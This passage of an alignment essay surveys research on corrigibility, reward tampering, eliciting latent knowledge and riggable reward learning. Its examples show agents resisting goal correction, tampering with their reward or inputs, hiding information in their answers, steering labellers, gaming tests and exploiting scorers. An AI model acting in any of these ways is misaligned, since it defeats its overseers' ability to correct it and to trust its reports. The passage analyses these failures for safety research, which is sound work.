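An agent that protects its present concept also protects any errors in it. Everitt and colleagues say a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If it were meant to learn its goal by updating that function, it would want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

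Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the choice with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward program mistakenly pays for rocks instead. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on special squares that switch the payment for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. Its behaviour depends on how it plans:

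| How the agent plans | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if it will never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and collects diamonds |
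| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |

The agent that plans as if nothing will change is a deliberate use of the ignorant agent from the 2016 paper. Its indifference seemed dangerous in that paper because the agent could damage itself, but here that indifference lets the user correct the goal. The designers have to decide whether it is more important for the agent to protect its goal from accidents or to let people change that goal.

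These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, for example, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) aims to remove the agent's reason to resist correction while keeping its foresight. It defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels were guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. The risk of being corrected after failing an anchor test gives an agent with such a goal no reason to avoid the test. The definition doesn't help if nobody notices that a correction is needed, and a loosened concept can escape notice in several ways.

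### Memorised exceptions

A concept can match every anchor while ignoring what the anchors have in common. Suppose a loosened concept accepts tools of any length, but 50 tiny objects in a set of 20,000 anchors are labeled "no". The concept could list those 50 objects as exceptions. Picking out one object from 20,000 takes 15 bits, so the list needs only 750 bits, which a network with millions of weights could easily store. The concept would then reject a 2 mm anchor but accept a copy that was 2.1 mm long.

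Designers assume that each anchor stands for similar cases, and a list of exceptions breaks that assumption. They can test for such a list by checking whether the labels carry over to slightly altered anchors, or by testing on held-out anchors. A penalty on complexity would favour a short rule about length over a list of 50 objects, but only if the world model still represents length. If it doesn't, the list may be the simplest way to fit the labels.

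### Anchors that no longer represent real objects

The anchors could also keep their labels because the agent represents them differently from the things it makes. Suppose the anchor scans all came from one scanner and share the same plain background. If the world model learns to distinguish an old scan from a tool on the workbench, the goal concept can apply one rule to scans and another to tools. The anchors would then show only how the agent classifies scans, not how it classifies the tools it makes.

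This breaks the assumption that an object has the same relevant features in a test as in the world. The designers could restore it by putting newly made tools through the same scanner and showing the agent some of the original anchor objects through its ordinary cameras. If the agent labels the same object differently when the camera changes, that indicates a problem.

An agent may also interfere with the input to its goal concept. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues let the agent add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward program that counts the diamonds in view will reward the agent for the fakes. They examine Hibbard's solution of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. This can work in the grid because the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes later, so tracking the real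 diamonds helps a world model predict what the agent will see.

But the reward program then has to interpret the agent's beliefs, so it can fail in the same way as a frozen readout. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a new world model records the same beliefs in the opposite order, an unchanged reward program will encourage the opposite behaviour.

An agent that protects its present goal therefore has a reason to keep its world model from changing, even if a better model is available. Alternatively, it could pair every change to the world model with a matching change to the reward program, as designers do when they refit a readout. That would be much more useful than keeping the old model, provided the goal was right to begin with. An agent that plans as if its world model will never change has no reason to interfere with it, but ordinary training could still change how the model records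 beliefs.

### One concept for answers and another for plans

An anchor test usually asks the agent to classify a case. The agent could answer by predicting what its designers would say, while its planner scores outcomes with a looser concept. The agent would label every anchor correctly, including new ones, because its predictions would be accurate.

The test assumes that the agent uses the same concept to produce its answers and to choose its plans. The designers could build the agent so that its planner must use the tested concept. They could also test the planner directly, by asking it to choose between making a copy of a "yes" anchor and making a copy of a "no" anchor that is easier to produce. These measures remove the split between answering and planning, but the shared concept might still be only a prediction of what people would say.

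Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why that is a problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would need information about such changes to predict the video correctly, so the researchers want to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

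"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two possible reporters. The direct translator takes the predictor's information about what happened and expresses it in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If a perfect fake has replaced the diamond in the vault, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. But the two give the same answer in every case that people can label correctly.

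Wrong labels make things worse, because training then favours the human simulator, which repeats people's mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that would distinguish the two reporters. For example, someone could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the case wrong, while one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 would get it right. The second reporter would still miss tampering that depends on physics people don't understand.

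AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. However, the predictor may have learned it through gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and turning it into science that people can understand might take far more computation. People could instead adopt the best world model that a search can find, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond. De Blanc's method tries to solve this problem by matching the structures of two models.

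A reporter could also get around changes to how it is trained. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers and describing a randomly chosen situation that fits the video. *ELK contest submission* proposes making the predictor rely on the reporter's answers, which would link those answers to the world model. A human simulator would leave out information that people lack, so predictions that require it would get worse. However, the reporter might pass the missing information to the predictor in a code hidden in its answers.

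Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and count a training method as a failure if they can describe any plausible situation in which it goes wrong. They say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. The direct translator might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what happened. The designers couldn't tell from the labels alone which reporter they had.

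### Influencing the labels

An agent might also influence the people who add or revise labels. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is worth 10 and the doctor's is worth 1, because the banker's is easier to achieve. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, which means it is choosing its goal rather than learning it.

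To define this precisely, let P(R|h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after a complete history h. The expected reward function is

e(h) = Σ P(R|h) × R, summed over the reward functions R.

The process is unriggable if, at every point, the agent's actions cannot change the average of e(h) over the possible futures. Otherwise it is riggable, because the agent can push the result towards a goal it finds easier.

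Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires the correct reward function, or its probabilities, to depend only on which environment μ the agent is in, so that

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) × P(μ|h), summed over the environments μ.

The agent's actions can then reveal facts about its goal but can't change them. The child's case depends on what it believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Type of learning |
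| --- | --- |
| The parents agree, but either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child has a 50% chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, so it can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But its choice still determines its career when the parents disagree.

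This kind of influence can have strange results. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without this change, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

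Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Their main theorem gives a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

The equivalent process may have odd goals, though. For the child with independent parents, let R_B be the banker's reward function and R_D the doctor's. If both parents would say "banker", the equivalent reward function is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D. If they would disagree, it is 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D. When the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is R_B, which matches her answer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out behaviour like the chess player's.

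Another theorem concerns agents that choose an action even though a different one would be better under every reward function they might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because being a banker is worth 9 points after that loss, while being a doctor is worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when such a sacrifice would be optimal after some relabelling of the reward functions (a substitution that preserves their weighted averages).

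A small simulation also showed that an agent could gain by refusing to learn. The agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked one of them, it treated the doctor and banker goals as equally likely. It therefore went for the banker's money without asking, which it valued at 4.9. Under the doctor's goal, the money was worth −0.1, while getting the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9. An agent that keeps several meanings of "screwdriver" could have the same reason not to ask which one its designers intended.

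As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the agent's goal as whatever reward function its designers would have written had they never turned it on. They compare this to a reward function that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago, because the agent can't influence either one. If the designers were instead going to fill the envelope in an hour, the agent could write its own message.

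If the designers labelled the anchors before the agent started working, the agent can't change what people decided then, though it may still reinterpret the cases. If people revise a label later, the agent might be able to influence the revision. To remove that influence, the designers could tell the agent to use the label that people would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

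With this approach, Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the fixed policy. For example, people might discover that a label is wrong only because of something the agent made. Armstrong and colleagues also say that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent", or "labelling" and "designer" in this case. If the agent learns these concepts too, they can drift, like the concept of a person in Hibbard's proposal.

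Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the agent treats labels as evidence about what people intended. Under suitable assumptions, its only reason to influence the labels is to make them more informative. This is mostly what the designers want, although an agent might forcefully interrogate people to learn their preferences. The method also depends on an accurate model of how people's labels relate to their intentions. An agent that doesn't account for its own persuasion might treat a label it talked someone into giving as good evidence of what that person intended.

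### Acting where there are no anchors

An agent could make things unlike any anchor, without tampering with the anchors or the labellers. Suppose all 20,000 anchors are solid objects at room temperature, and the goal concept doesn't specify a material. The agent discovers it can make screwdrivers out of ice very cheaply. It then makes only ice screwdrivers, and still labels every anchor correctly.

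The designers had assumed that the anchors covered the kinds of things the agent would make. Labelling an ice screwdriver "no" wouldn't rule out a wax one, just as labelling one poison wouldn't rule out the others. It would be better to have people label a random sample of what the agent has made. If half the products are bad, ten random inspections have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing them all. The designers should choose the sample after production, so that the agent can't make good screwdrivers for inspection and ice ones for everyone else.

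Inspections, like Christiano's random checks on burritos, find the problem only after the agent has made some bad products, which is acceptable for ice but not for poison. They also fail if people can't recognise a bad product. In the vault example, people can label the training cases because a weak AI chose the actions, but a stronger AI may choose actions that people can't understand.

### Selection without intent

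A loosened concept can pass the anchors even if the agent has no wish to change its goal. The designers reject updates that fail the anchors and accept some that pass, so any drift that gets through is of a kind the anchors miss. If each accepted update has a 0.5% chance of such drift, and the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such drift in 100 updates is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰,

or about 39%. For 500 updates it is about 92%.

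The way designers choose among the updates can increase this risk, even if no version plans it. Suppose they train ten versions in each round, and each version has a 0.1% chance of drift that the anchors miss. If they pick at random from the versions that pass, the chance of accepting such drift at least once in 100 rounds is about 10%. If they instead pick the version that reports the most successes, and a version with a loosened concept always reports the most, they will accept a drifted version whenever one is among the ten, and the chance rises to about 63%.

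The designers can avoid rewarding drift by using one fixed concept to count every version's successes. A version that makes 2 mm screwdrivers would score zero, as it does in the table when the agent uses its present concept. The designers would have to store the old world model with the old goal concept. The fixed concept would also penalise some genuine refinements, so they would need to check rejected versions as well as accepted ones.

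*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, warns that repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research non-profit METR, describes OpenAI agents that took an interest in exploiting a test's automated scorer (discussed in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). Neither the paper nor the report shows an agent redefining its goal. An agent can try to fool a scorer without changing its own idea of a correct answer.
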